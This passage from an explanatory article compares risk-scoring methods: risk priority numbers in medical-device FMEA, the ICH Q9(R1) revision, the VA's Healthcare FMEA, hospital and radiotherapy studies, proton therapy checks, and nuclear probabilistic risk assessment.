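Security raises a similar problem, because attackers choose their targets. A weakness that nobody has used for years can become dangerous once someone publishes a working attack. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore asks manufacturers to assess exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use a weakness, instead of estimating probability from past incidents. Its 2016 guidance on devices already in use combines exploitability with the severity of harm to patients in a matrix, to help manufacturers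 decide whether the risk is under control. Exploitability depends partly on whether an attack can come over a network, how much skill it takes and whether attack code is already in circulation.

The FDA's guidance suggests rating exploitability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System or a similar tool. Version 3 of the system multiplies numbers that experts assigned to categories such as "network" and "physical access", so part of the objection to RPNs also applies to it. Exploitability still has a practical advantage over a guessed frequency, because a security tester can try the attack and see how hard it is.

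### The dispute over RPNs in device files

In OpenRegulatory's *Don't Use Risk Priority Numbers In Your Risk Analysis (ISO 14971)* (2025), Oliver Eidel, a doctor and software engineer who runs a consultancy for device makers, calls the number "a terrible idea" that puts a company's compliance at risk. He argues that every number in a risk analysis must lie between 0 and 1, because only probabilities can be multiplied sensibly. Detection and the effect of a control measure can both be expressed as probabilities.

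Eidel is right about the multiplication but wrong about what the standard requires. ISO 14971 permits qualitative estimates, and van Vroonhoven's sample chart labels its levels with words such as "remote" and "probable". A probability can also be as much a guess as a rating. The better argument for probabilities is that, unlike RPNs, they can be corrected using the number of injuries that occur. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to collect information after a device goes on sale. If the pump maker expected one brain injury in 10,000 uses and 200,000 uses produce 60 instead of 20, the estimate was three times too low.

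Some defenders of FMEA have also given up the RPN. In a reply to an article in Quality Digest, a consultant objected that critics were attacking an outdated version of the method. The consultant wrote that a proper design FMEA includes hazard analysis and that a risk matrix has replaced the RPN. The consultant's firm had advised its clients against RPNs since 1990.

Others keep the number but limit its role. Bijan Elahi, a risk specialist at the device maker Medtronic who contributed to ISO 14971, includes FMEA worksheets with RPNs among the templates in a textbook. As Elahi (2022), in *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices*, sets them out, the ratings run from 1 to 5 and the highest RPN is 125. Each row also records whether the failure affects safety, and the answer changes what the team must do:

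| RPN | No effect on safety | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 53–125 | Add provisions that compensate for the failure | Add provisions that compensate for the failure |
| 13–52 | Reduce the RPN if feasible | Reduce the RPN as far as possible |
| 1–12 | No further reduction required | Reduce the RPN as far as possible |

A low RPN never justifies ending work on a failure that could hurt someone, which is consistent with the European duty to reduce risk. The book has a separate template for assessing and controlling risks. The software worksheet also includes a grid of severity and detection, without occurrence, presumably because the frequency of a programming error is so hard to estimate.

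The detection scale in these templates is a weak point. It bases each rating on the share of failures that a control catches:

| Detection rating | Share caught | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Less than 0.1% | More than 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.1% to 1% | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 10% to 90% | 10% to 90% |
| 1 | At least 90% | At most 10% |

A potentially fatal failure with a severity of 5, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 5 has an RPN of 75. If a new control improves the detection score to 3, the RPN falls by 40 per cent to 45, which takes it out of the top band. But at least nine out of ten failures still go undetected, so the number of undetected failures falls by a tenth at most. Even a scale with measurable levels can therefore mislead when a team multiplies the level numbers instead of the shares of failures missed.

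### The 2023 revision of ICH Q9

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings drug regulators and companies together to agree on common guidelines. Its guideline on managing risks to the quality of medicines, Q9, dates from 2005, and regulators adopted the revised version, ICH's *Quality Risk Management Q9(R1)* (2023), in January 2023. FDA's *Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management* (2023) made it US guidance in May, and it took effect in the European Union on 26 July, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023).

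The guideline has the same two-part definition of risk as ISO 14971 but is more open to detection scores. It notes that some tools use detectability as a separate factor, and that in other methods detection controls still matter because they can lower the probability of harm. It still lists both FMEA and FMECA as tools. It describes the result of an FMECA as a relative risk score for ranking failure modes, which fits the RPN, although the guideline does not use that name. It recommends FMECA mostly for manufacturing processes.

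The revision grew out of disappointment with how companies had applied the original. FDA's slides, *ICH Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management*, state that the benefits "have not yet been fully realized" and list high subjectivity as one of four shortcomings. ICH's planning paper for the revision blamed "highly subjective risk scoring methods" among other causes, as quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Shining a Light on the Long Shadow of Subjectivity*. At a conference that September, the FDA's Alex Viehmann argued that high subjectivity conflicts with the guideline's first principle, which is that companies should base their evaluation of risk on scientific knowledge and link it to the protection of patients (Murphy, 2023, *ICH Q9 R1 Hits Major Milestones for the Pharmaceutical Industry*).

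A new section of the guideline attributes subjectivity to differences in how people perceive hazards, vague risk questions and badly designed scoring scales. ICH accepts that companies can't eliminate subjectivity, but says they can control it by addressing bias, using the tools properly and drawing on as much relevant data as possible.

Another new section treats formality as a spectrum. The more uncertain, important or complex a matter is, the more formal the process should be. At the formal end, a team from several departments may work with an experienced facilitator, use a recognised tool such as FMEA and write a separate report. At the informal end, staff may use no such tool and record the outcome in existing quality documents. A company therefore doesn't need a scored worksheet for every small decision, but it can't use a lack of staff or money to justify a less formal process.

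### Regulators' warnings about RPNs

The training material that ICH released in October 2023 criticizes the RPN by name. One set of slides, *Subjectivity in Quality Risk Management*, lists over-reliance on RPNs as a source of subjectivity. According to the slides, the number is meant to inform priorities, and companies should not accept a risk based on its RPN alone. They should add a second consideration, such as a rule to reduce any high-severity risk as far as possible. Any threshold needs a clear scientific basis, and companies should take particular care when an RPN is close to it. The slides also suggest expressing risks in other ways.

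They also put prevention ahead of detection and advise against relying on checks at the end of production. For example, suppose one vial in 100 is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20 vials from a large batch. All 20 will be clean with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the test misses the contamination about four times out of five. Such a test should not get a good detection rating, even if the procedure is well established.

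Inspectors have made similar complaints in public. *Critical Deficiencies Undermine QRM Effectiveness* (Ava O'Donnell, 2025) reports on a panel at an industry conference in London, where Graham Carroll, a senior inspector at the British medicines regulator, said that how companies score risks and justify the scores has long been a challenge in inspections. Carroll warned that most risks below a rigid threshold receive no attention. Carroll also said that some companies rate a risk as medium if they have two ways of detecting a problem and low if they have three, with little idea of how well any of them works. Three independent checks that each catch 10 per cent of faults still miss 73 per cent between them, far more than the 5 per cent missed by a single check that catches 95 per cent.

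Kevin O'Donnell, an Irish inspector who led ICH's work on the revision, asked the audience to imagine having no RPN thresholds. With a threshold of 60, a score of 62 requires a company to reduce the risk, while a score of 58 often requires nothing. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 can't produce either score, but they can produce 56 and 63. A failure rated 7 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 1 for detection scores 56. Raising its occurrence to 9 gives 63, so a one-point disagreement between experts decides whether the company acts.

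These are warnings about misuse, and the published account of the panel mentions no company that inspectors penalised for using RPNs. Arie Menachem, who oversees audits at the drug maker Novo Nordisk, recommended risk grids that use words instead of numbers. The consultant Mark Durivage, in *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, suggests that drug makers adopt the car industry's action priority. Kevin O'Donnell's proposal, which would work with any of these methods, adds worksheet columns where the team must name the manufacturing controls that justify each rating. An inspector can then check whether those controls exist and work.

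## Hospitals and radiotherapy: one replacement and one field that kept the number

ISO 14971 applies to companies that make medical devices, but patients are also harmed by mistakes in a hospital's own procedures, such as a missed dose or a mislabelled blood sample. In 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, replaced the RPN for these procedures with a score that leaves out detection. Radiotherapy departments adopted the RPN later and still use it, although their own specialists have listed its faults. Studies of hospital teams suggest that the formula is only part of the problem, because two teams can analyse the same procedure and list largely different failures.

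### Why the VA wrote its own method

In July 2001, the accreditation body for American hospitals, now called the Joint Commission, began requiring them to run a programme for finding risks to patients before anyone gets hurt. Each hospital had to pick at least one high-risk process a year, identify its failure modes and redesign the process to prevent the worst of them. According to *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016), the standard did not require FMEA, but the Commission clearly expected hospitals to use it.

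The VA's patient safety centre had already tried ordinary FMEA on care processes. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) explains that staff had to modify the standard definitions of all three ratings, and that severity consistently came out as 10. On the standard scale, a 10 meant the failure could cause death or injury, and most failures in patient care can injure somebody. If every failure has a severity of 10, the RPN varies only with occurrence and detection, and a mistake that keeps a patient in hospital for an extra day gets the same severity rating as one that kills.

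This complaint is about the severity scale, not multiplication, so the VA could have kept the RPN and rewritten only the scale. It rewrote the scale and also removed detection from the score. The VA took the severity and probability definitions for its new method, Healthcare FMEA, from the system its staff already used to classify accidents and near misses, and it adapted a decision tree from food safety. The VA still recommended traditional FMEA for medical equipment, so the replacement covered only care processes.

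### A table made of products

A Healthcare FMEA team puts each failure mode into one of four severity categories and one of four probability categories, then reads a hazard score from a table:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (several times a year) | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Occasional (several times in one to two years) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Uncommon (once in two to five years) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
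| Remote (once in five to 30 years) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The VA National Center for Patient Safety's course handout, *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*, describes the table as a replacement for the RPN and confirms that each score is a severity value from 1 to 4 multiplied by a probability value from 1 to 4. The VA therefore dropped one factor and shortened the scales but kept multiplying ranks.

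Some of the ties are troubling. A catastrophic event, such as a death, that may happen once in five to 30 years scores 4, the same as an event that injures nobody but happens several times a year. However, the score alone does not determine how a hazard is handled.

### One failure in the decision tree

DeRosier and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictitious team that studies a laboratory test for prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood that can point to prostate cancer. One failure mode is that a technician misreads the result. The team rates it as moderate, because it might lengthen a patient's stay or require more care, and as frequent:

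2 × 4 = 8

Four questions then determine whether the team has to act:

1. Is the hazard score 8 or higher? If so, skip the next question.
2. Is this step a single-point weakness, meaning that its failure would bring down the whole process or harm someone? If not, stop.
3. Does an effective control measure already exist? If so, stop.
4. Is the hazard so obvious that staff will discover it before it interferes with the task? If so, stop. If not, act.

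The misread result has a score of 8, no existing control, and nothing that would make the mistake obvious, so the team continues. It lists the possible causes and takes each one through the same questions:

| Cause | Score | Decision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician is tired | 6 | Act | A second technician confirms readings during double shifts |
| The technician is busy and distracted | 8 | Act | The laboratory restricts access and has a single line for incoming calls |
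| The lighting is poor | 2 | Stop | None, because the user would notice and has a second source |
| The instrument's display is confusing | 8 | Act | The hospital buys new equipment |

Tiredness scores only 6, so a threshold of 8 alone would have excluded it. The team acts on it because the reading is a single-point weakness. Asking whether a step is a single-point weakness can also keep a rare but fatal failure, which scores 4, from being excluded.

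Gas cylinders illustrate the third question. Relying on a cylinder's colour to identify the gas is a single-point weakness, because dirt, chipped paint or bad light can mislead staff. But if every connector has the correct pattern of pins, the wrong cylinder will not fit, and the team can stop there.

Detection is now a yes-or-no question, so a slightly better inspection can't move a failure slightly down the list. But a "yes" ends the analysis even for a catastrophic failure, so that answer has more influence on the result than any single detection rating has in an RPN. The VA limits this influence by setting a strict test for "obvious" and requiring the team to record why whenever it stops.

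The VA introduced the method to all 163 of its medical centres in August 2001, and its staff had completed hundreds of analyses by 2009, according to PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration*. *Risks in Antibiotic Substitution Following Medicine Shortage* describes how six European hospitals used the method in 2018 and 2019 to study what can go wrong when a shortage forces them to substitute one antibiotic for another. This widespread use shows that hospital staff find the method workable. DeRosier and colleagues report favourable first reactions but do not compare the method's results with those of an ordinary RPN.

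### Two teams and the same antibiotics

Researchers at the School of Pharmacy in London ran the best-known tests of hospital FMEA. They recruited one team at each of two teaching hospitals in the same English trust and asked both to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that require blood tests to check the dose. Both teams used ordinary FMEA with an RPN.

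Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their ratings and RPNs also differed markedly, so the two hospitals would have spent their money on different problems. In a thesis based on this work, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) concludes that teams map a process reliably but do not identify or score its failures reliably.

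Teams do not always disagree this much. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), two teams studied how a Sri Lankan teaching hospital dispenses medicines. They listed 48 and 42 failure modes, and 69 of the 90 entries were common to both. Agreement was probably easier because all the members were pharmacists examining one department's work, whereas the London researchers' teams came from several professions and two hospitals.

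### Four tests of validity

The London group also compared the two analyses with outside evidence, because teams can agree and still be wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes four tests.

A researcher shadowed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories and watched nurses prepare the drugs. The researcher's flowchart had the same main steps as the teams' maps, but the maps were more detailed.

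In the second test, the researchers asked 56 other professionals what the teams had missed. Three replied, all senior doctors. One pointed out that the lists left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age, and thought some failures deserved a much higher priority. Another questioned the evidence behind the rating scales, and the third had no objections. Three replies are too few to measure anything, but the missing allergy check is still a serious gap.

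The third test used the trust's database of reported incidents, which contained 22 relevant incidents from three years. Thirteen matched a failure on the teams' lists. Seven of the nine that did not match were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the sample. The other two involved a prescription for the wrong route, for example by mouth instead of into a vein.

The researchers also compared the teams' ratings with those of staff who reported real incidents. The teams gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7, while the staff recorded no harm or minor harm. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff expected most to recur about once a year.

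This comparison is weaker than it looks. The teams estimated the harm a failure could cause, whereas the incident reports described harm that had occurred. Hospital databases also miss most incidents. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which reporting systems caught about 6 per cent of the adverse events found by a review of patient records, and 1 per cent of prescribing errors. If a failure happened every month for three years, the database would contain about two of the 36 events at the higher rate and probably none at the lower, so a nearly empty database is compatible with the teams' estimates.

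The published correlations, 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability, are also weak evidence. The paper reports both as non-significant, but a rank correlation as high as 0.77 would normally miss significance only with about seven pairs of values or fewer. Either the comparison had very few pairs or the figures contain a mistake. The omitted doses are much better evidence, because under-reporting can't explain why a failure that staff did report was missing from both lists.

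The fourth test was an argument and used no hospital data. Shebl and colleagues repeated the objection to multiplying ordinal ratings.

### Faults of the number and faults of the teams

Only the fourth test is evidence against the RPN in particular. The failure to list omitted doses, the small overlap between the lists and the conflicting ratings all arise before the ratings are multiplied. A team that forgets omitted doses will also leave them out of a risk matrix, an action priority table or a fault tree. Shebl and colleagues did not test Healthcare FMEA, but they assume it shares at least some of these problems. There is good reason to agree, since its decision tree can only sort failures the team has thought of.

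The RPN can still magnify disagreement between teams because it multiplies the three ratings. If one team rates a failure 6 on every scale and another rates it 8, the RPNs are 216 and 512. In a method with four broad categories, both teams might well have chosen the same ones.

Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that different procedures for combining team members' scores can put failures in a different order, and that members of one team varied considerably in their ratings. They favour scoring by consensus over a mathematical procedure because discussion brings out the reasons for a disagreement. A consensus can hide uncertainty, though, because the worksheet then shows one rating instead of several.

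In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (2012), Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber advise against using FMEA to set priorities quantitatively, but they see value in bringing several professions together to map a process. Shebl and colleagues also suggest that teams consult audits and incident reports when they list failures. This is their most useful recommendation because it addresses the fault that changing the formula cannot fix.

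### Radiotherapy adopts the number

Radiotherapy has long had quality checks, but most of them concern machines. In 2003 the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) set up Task Group 100 to find a way to decide which checks matter most. In the group's report, published in 2016, Huq and colleagues argue that many errors come from the way work passes between people rather than from faulty equipment, and that clinics' procedures differ too much for one checklist to suit them all.

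The group recommends that a clinic map its treatment process, carry out an FMEA with an RPN for each failure, and use fault trees to see how errors could reach the patient. It demonstrates this on intensity-modulated radiotherapy, which varies the strength of the beam to fit the shape of a tumour. Of 216 failure modes, the group singled out the top fifth by RPN and any others with a severity above 8.

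Radiotherapy kept the number as a recommendation, and no regulation required it. Huq and colleagues write that the report is "emphatically not intended for prescriptive or regulatory purposes". They tell clinics not to copy the example programme and not to suddenly drop existing checks because an analysis ranks them low.

Many clinics followed the recommendation. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 62 studies, of which 75 per cent used FMEA. Its tables show that clinics agree little about what an RPN means. Some classed a failure as high-risk above an RPN of 80, others above 100, 125, 150 or 300, and others took the top ten failures or the top fifth. More than a dozen studies added a separate rule for severity.

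About a tenth of the studies used system theoretic process analysis, which has no such score. It identifies instructions and actions that could make a system unsafe, even when nothing has broken. In one study of radiosurgery, which delivers a high dose to a small target, this analysis identified 83 unsafe actions and 472 ways they could come about. Without scores to rank them, a clinic still has to decide which to address first. An FMEA of the same treatment listed 132 failure modes and used an RPN threshold of 300 to narrow them to eight.

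The German medical physics society leaves the choice of method open. It applied a risk matrix, the RPN and action priority to the same breast radiotherapy example and explained each for first-time users, according to *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice*.

### Two rankings for lung cancer treatment

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a trial of Task Group 100's scoring at a British cancer centre, on a service that treats about 350 lung patients a year. A physicist drafted a list of 34 failure modes, and a team of seven rated them separately before meeting to agree on the ratings. For half of the failure modes, the individual ratings differed by more than five points on at least one scale. After the meeting, the list had 36 entries. The work took just under 30 hours of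 staff time, which is modest for a radiotherapy FMEA.

Gilmore and Rowbottom ranked the final list twice, once by RPN and once by a severity-first code like Wheeler's, with each rating lowered by one.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff coach a patient's breathing when it isn't necessary | 5 | 8 | 10 | 400 | 479 |
| Staff override a failed dose check | 9 | 4 | 10 | 360 | 839 |
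| Staff treat the wrong patient | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 911 |

Unnecessary coaching ranked first by RPN. It makes the tumour move more, so the beam has to cover a larger area. Treating the wrong patient was not in the top ten by RPN but tied for third by the code. Only four failure modes were in both top tens.

The RPN ranking is defensible even though it conflicts with the code, because the centre already checks every patient's identity and takes images before treatment, while it had little chance of noticing the coaching error. The car industry's table would also give the coaching error a high priority and the wrong patient a low one, although this comparison is rough because the rating scales differ. Under Healthcare FMEA, the team would answer the plainer question of whether the identity check is an effective control, and would have to write down why if it said yes.

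The centre then compared its list with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years, in which it treated 750 patients. Thirteen of the incidents were not on the list. Six were delays and three were problems with appointments, so most of the gaps were less serious than a missing allergy check. In two more serious incidents, staff had failed to take weekly images. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes and recommend combining FMEA with incident reports, much as the London group did for antibiotics.

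### Proton therapy and a defence of the RPN

The fullest defence of the RPN in any field comes from people who accept nearly all the objections to it. A working group of the Particle Therapy Co-Operative Group (PTCOG), an international body for treatment with protons and heavier particles, wanted to compare ways of checking a patient's plan before treatment. It studied pencil beam scanning, in which a thin proton beam sweeps across the tumour. Clinics have three main ways to check such a plan:

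- They can deliver it to a detector, usually in water or plastic, and measure the dose.
- They can run the beam without the patient and reconstruct the dose from the machine's log files.
- They can have a second, independent program calculate the dose.

In the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, experts rated 44 failure modes first without any check and then with each of the three methods. The working group added up the RPNs and compared the totals:

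change in risk score = (sum of RPNs with the method ÷ sum of RPNs without it) − 1

Log files lowered the total by 40.3 per cent, measurements by 34.7 per cent and a second calculation by 8.5 per cent.

The group lists five faults of the RPN, including the familiar problems with ordinal ratings, ties and thresholds. It says that multiplying the ratings increases their uncertainty, and it cites a study in which experienced assessors' RPNs differed by a factor of ten. Experts may also confuse occurrence with detection when it is unclear what counts as catching an error in time. The group concedes that the RPN is not reliably suited to its original purpose of setting priorities.

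The working group still used the RPN, partly for practical reasons. Task Group 100 had made it familiar, and the group wanted continuity. It left out fault trees because they need fairly accurate data from a system that runs under fairly constant conditions, and proton clinics can't supply such data. People, procedures or communication were the root cause of 33 of the 44 failure modes, and nobody has a table of failure rates for those causes.

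The group also answers that it treats the RPN as a "monotone surrogate score", which should rise when the true risk rises but does not measure by how much. The group uses RPNs to study how a checking method changes the scores in one workflow, with the same experts using the same scales throughout, rather than to decide whether an RPN of 200 is acceptable. It draws conclusions from patterns across many failure modes instead of single rankings.

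Comparing everything with the same starting point avoids misleading results, because preparing for a check can itself change the risk, for example when staff have to export extra files. Suppose that a failure mode has an RPN of 100 without any check. Under one method it falls to 50 during preparation and to 25 after the check. Under another it falls to 80 and then to 25. Measured from the RPN after preparation, the second check looks more effective, with a cut of 69 per cent against 50. Measured from the original 100, both methods achieve a cut of 75 per cent.

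The group also weights each failure mode by its original RPN, so a large percentage change in a trivial failure can't dominate the result. The weighted average of the individual percentage changes then equals the percentage change in the total RPN.

### Where the defence holds and where it fails

The argument works for a single failure mode. If a check lowers the detection rating and leaves severity and occurrence unchanged, the RPN falls whatever numbers the scale uses as labels, which matches the experts' judgment that the check helps.

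Adding up scores for different failure modes makes sense only if a fall of 100 points means about the same reduction in risk wherever it occurs. A score that is merely monotone does not guarantee this. Suppose a clinic has two failure modes, rated (8, 3, 10) and (5, 5, 10) for severity, occurrence and detection. Method A lowers the first mode's detection rating to 5, and method B lowers the second mode's detection rating to 5.

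No check: 240 + 250 = 490

Method A: 120 + 250 = 370, a reduction of 24.5%

Method B: 240 + 125 = 365, a reduction of 25.5%

Method B wins. Now apply the relabelling test by changing severity level 8 to 8.5.

No check: 255 + 250 = 505

Method A: 127.5 + 250 = 377.5, a reduction of 25.2%

Method B: 255 + 125 = 380, a reduction of 24.8%

Method A wins. Using the same scale throughout does not prevent this, because the result depends on which scale it is.

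The order of two methods would hold under any labels if one of them had ratings at least as good as the other's for every failure mode. The working group found that this was not true of log files and measurements. Log files did best where the machine delivers and records the treatment, while measurements helped more broadly, including in planning and preparation. Log files' lead over measurements, less than six percentage points, could therefore depend on the labels. The gap between log files and a second calculation is so wide that small changes to the labels are unlikely to close it.

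The weights are RPNs too, so they have the same weakness as the scores. In the British lung study, the coaching error would weigh ten times as much as treating the wrong patient. Improving the detection score for the coaching error from 10 to 9 would take 40 points off the total, while improving the score for a wrong patient from 2 to 1 would take off only 20.

Combining ratings across many failure modes reduces the effect of random disagreement, because ratings that are too high and too low partly cancel, but it can't remove a preference that the experts share. They may share one here because the project grew out of a 2018 workshop on log files, and people who know a method well may rate it more generously, or more harshly, than others would. The group acknowledges that uncertainty is the main practical weakness and recommends a moderator and anonymous scoring, which protects people from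 pressure but doesn't make their errors independent.

The working group's advice is more cautious than its percentages. It recommends combining the methods, using each in the part of the workflow where it is strongest, and warns clinics not to rely mainly on log files until they have validated the logs and the data transfers behind them. This advice hardly depends on the RPN, because it follows from which failures each method can catch. For example, a log file can't reveal an error that the machine never records, whatever the error's severity rating.

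The group notes that its framework would also work with other scores, so a clinic could repeat the calculation with different labels and see whether the order changes. It could learn more by putting known errors into test plans and counting how many each method catches, as electronics engineers do with faults in a circuit. Most of the 44 failure modes begin with people or procedures, but many lead to a wrong plan or dose, which a tester can reproduce.

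## Nuclear power: probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear regulators never relied on the RPN, so they had no need to withdraw it. Their early rules listed accidents that a plant had to survive, but gave no way to estimate how likely a worse accident was. To estimate this, American engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates how often accident sequences occur and their consequences, with stated uncertainty. Regulators now use PRA results alongside the older rules.

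### Safety rules without probabilities

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, early reactor safety was conservative and qualitative. Designers picked a set of serious accidents, such as the break of a large cooling pipe, and used pessimistic assumptions to show that the plant could withstand them. They also put several layers of protection between the fuel and the public, a principle called defense in depth. Such rules are deterministic, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines as assessing safety without considering how likely an event is.

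One such rule is that a safety system must still work if any single component fails. Engineers can check this with an FMEA by asking, for each part, whether the system would still work if that part failed. A system with a spare pump passes whether its pumps fail on one start in 100 or one in 10,000. The check doesn't cover accidents that need two failures at once.

The gap mattered because the possible consequences were so large. In 1957 a government report, WASH-740, estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people, but it did not calculate the probability of such an accident. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) made the first full calculation in 1975.

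### Event trees and fault trees

A PRA starts with initiating events, which disturb normal operation and require safety systems to respond. They include pipe breaks, power cuts, fires and earthquakes. Analysts estimate how often each one happens.

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat long after a reactor shuts down, so it still needs water to cool it. Suppose a plant loses its normal water supply once in 100 years and has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the fuel alone. If both pumps fail, the fuel overheats and the reactor core is damaged.

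The event tree for this accident branches first on whether the reactor shuts down, then on whether the backup pumps deliver water. Each path through the tree ends in a safe state or in core damage. Analysts calculate the frequency of a path by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each outcome along the path.

Fault trees supply those probabilities. Here the unwanted event is "no water from the backup pumps". Both pumps have to fail, so the tree joins them with an "and". A pump fails if its motor doesn't start or its valve doesn't open, so the tree joins these causes with an "or". Suppose that each pump fails on one start in 100. If the failures are independent and the reactor always shuts down, the frequency of core damage is:

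1/100 per year × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁶ per year

### Failures with a common cause

Like the two boiler shut-off units, two pumps in the same plant are rarely independent. In 1979, the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania started as designed, but no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes because two valves were shut.

Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps. The shared cause then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each pump fails on its own 9 times in 1,000:

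Both pumps fail: 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

Core damage: 1/100 per year × 0.001081 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year

The frequency is about 11 times as high as before, although each pump still fails on one start in 100. Each pump's occurrence rating in an FMEA would therefore stay the same, and so would its RPN.

Scoring row by row can't show the difference. If the team counts the second pump when it scores the first pump's failure, the failure looks harmless because the spare takes over. If the team leaves the spare out, the failure gets the top severity, as it would in a plant with only one pump. The team could add a row for the shared cause, but it would have no valid way to combine that row's RPN with the others or with the frequency of the initiating event.

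### Minimal cut sets and importance measures

From the fault tree, a computer program derives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event. Suppose that, apart from the shared cause, each motor fails on 6 starts in 1,000 and each valve on 3. The cut sets for the two pumps are:

| Failures after the loss of the normal water supply | Probability | Core damage per year | Share of total |
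|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause disables both pumps | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 92.5% |
| Both motors | 0.000036 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3% |
| One pump's motor and the other's valve (two cut sets) | 0.000036 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3% |
| Both valves | 0.000009 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.8% |

Halving the failure rate of both motors would lower the total by only 4 per cent. A third identical pump would barely help, since the shared cause would probably disable it too. A third pump of a different design that also fails on one start in 100, but for unrelated reasons, would divide the total by 100.

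Importance measures express such comparisons as numbers. One measure is the share of the total risk that involves a given failure, which is 92.5 per cent for the shared cause and 5 per cent for either motor. Another is how much the risk rises if a component is certain to fail. With one pump out for repair, core damage after the loss of water requires only the failure of the other:

1/100 per year × 1/100 = 10⁻⁴ per year

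This is more than nine times the normal figure. An ordinary motor failure contributes little to the risk, but operators should not leave a pump out of service for long. An RPN provides only one ranking, so it can't express both findings.

### Failure data and human error

Failure probabilities come from tests and operating records. A single plant has few failures to count, so analysts combine its record with the industry's. If they give the industry's record the weight of 2 failures in 200 starts, and the plant has had none in 100, the combined estimate is 2 in 300. A good record at the plant lowers the estimate, but a short run without failures can't reduce it to zero.

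Human error is harder to quantify. Analysts estimate the chance of a mistake from the task, the time available, the training and the working conditions, much as railway engineers give points to a driver. If the operators in the example can connect a fire pump by hand and fail one time in ten, the frequency of core damage falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Analysts give less credit for later actions by the same crew because those actions are not independent of the earlier ones.

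### Ranges instead of single figures

Because no one knows these inputs exactly, analysts give each a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value from each range, calculates the frequency of core damage, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a range of frequencies.

The draws have to respect what the components have in common. Suppose that a type of pump may fail on either 2 or 18 starts in 1,000, and that analysts consider the two values equally likely. The average is 10 in 1,000, and squaring it gives a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴ that two pumps fail. But if both pumps are of this type, the same value applies to both:

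(0.002² + 0.018²) ÷ 2 = 1.64 × 10⁻⁴

The correct average is 64 per cent higher, even without a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) tells analysts to correlate such values. It distinguishes this uncertainty about inputs from uncertainty about the model, such as how to represent human behaviour, and from uncertainty about what the analysis leaves out. Analysts can test the choice of model by trying alternatives. Omissions are harder to deal with, because analysts cannot calculate the size of a risk they have not analysed.

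### The Reactor Safety Study and its error bounds

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 to help Congress decide the future of a law on liability for nuclear accidents. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, analysed two plants with event trees and fault trees. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

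The NRC announced the final report with a press release full of reassuring comparisons. One was that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study and its executive summary, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

The review by Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but not the confidence in its results. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said the group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk of an accident, but was sure the team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". The NRC's statement on the review, which the commission's chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, attributes this to too little data, an inability to quantify common-cause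 failures, and questionable statistical methods. The review also found that the study's staff had evaded some valid criticism and that the executive summary gave too favourable a picture.

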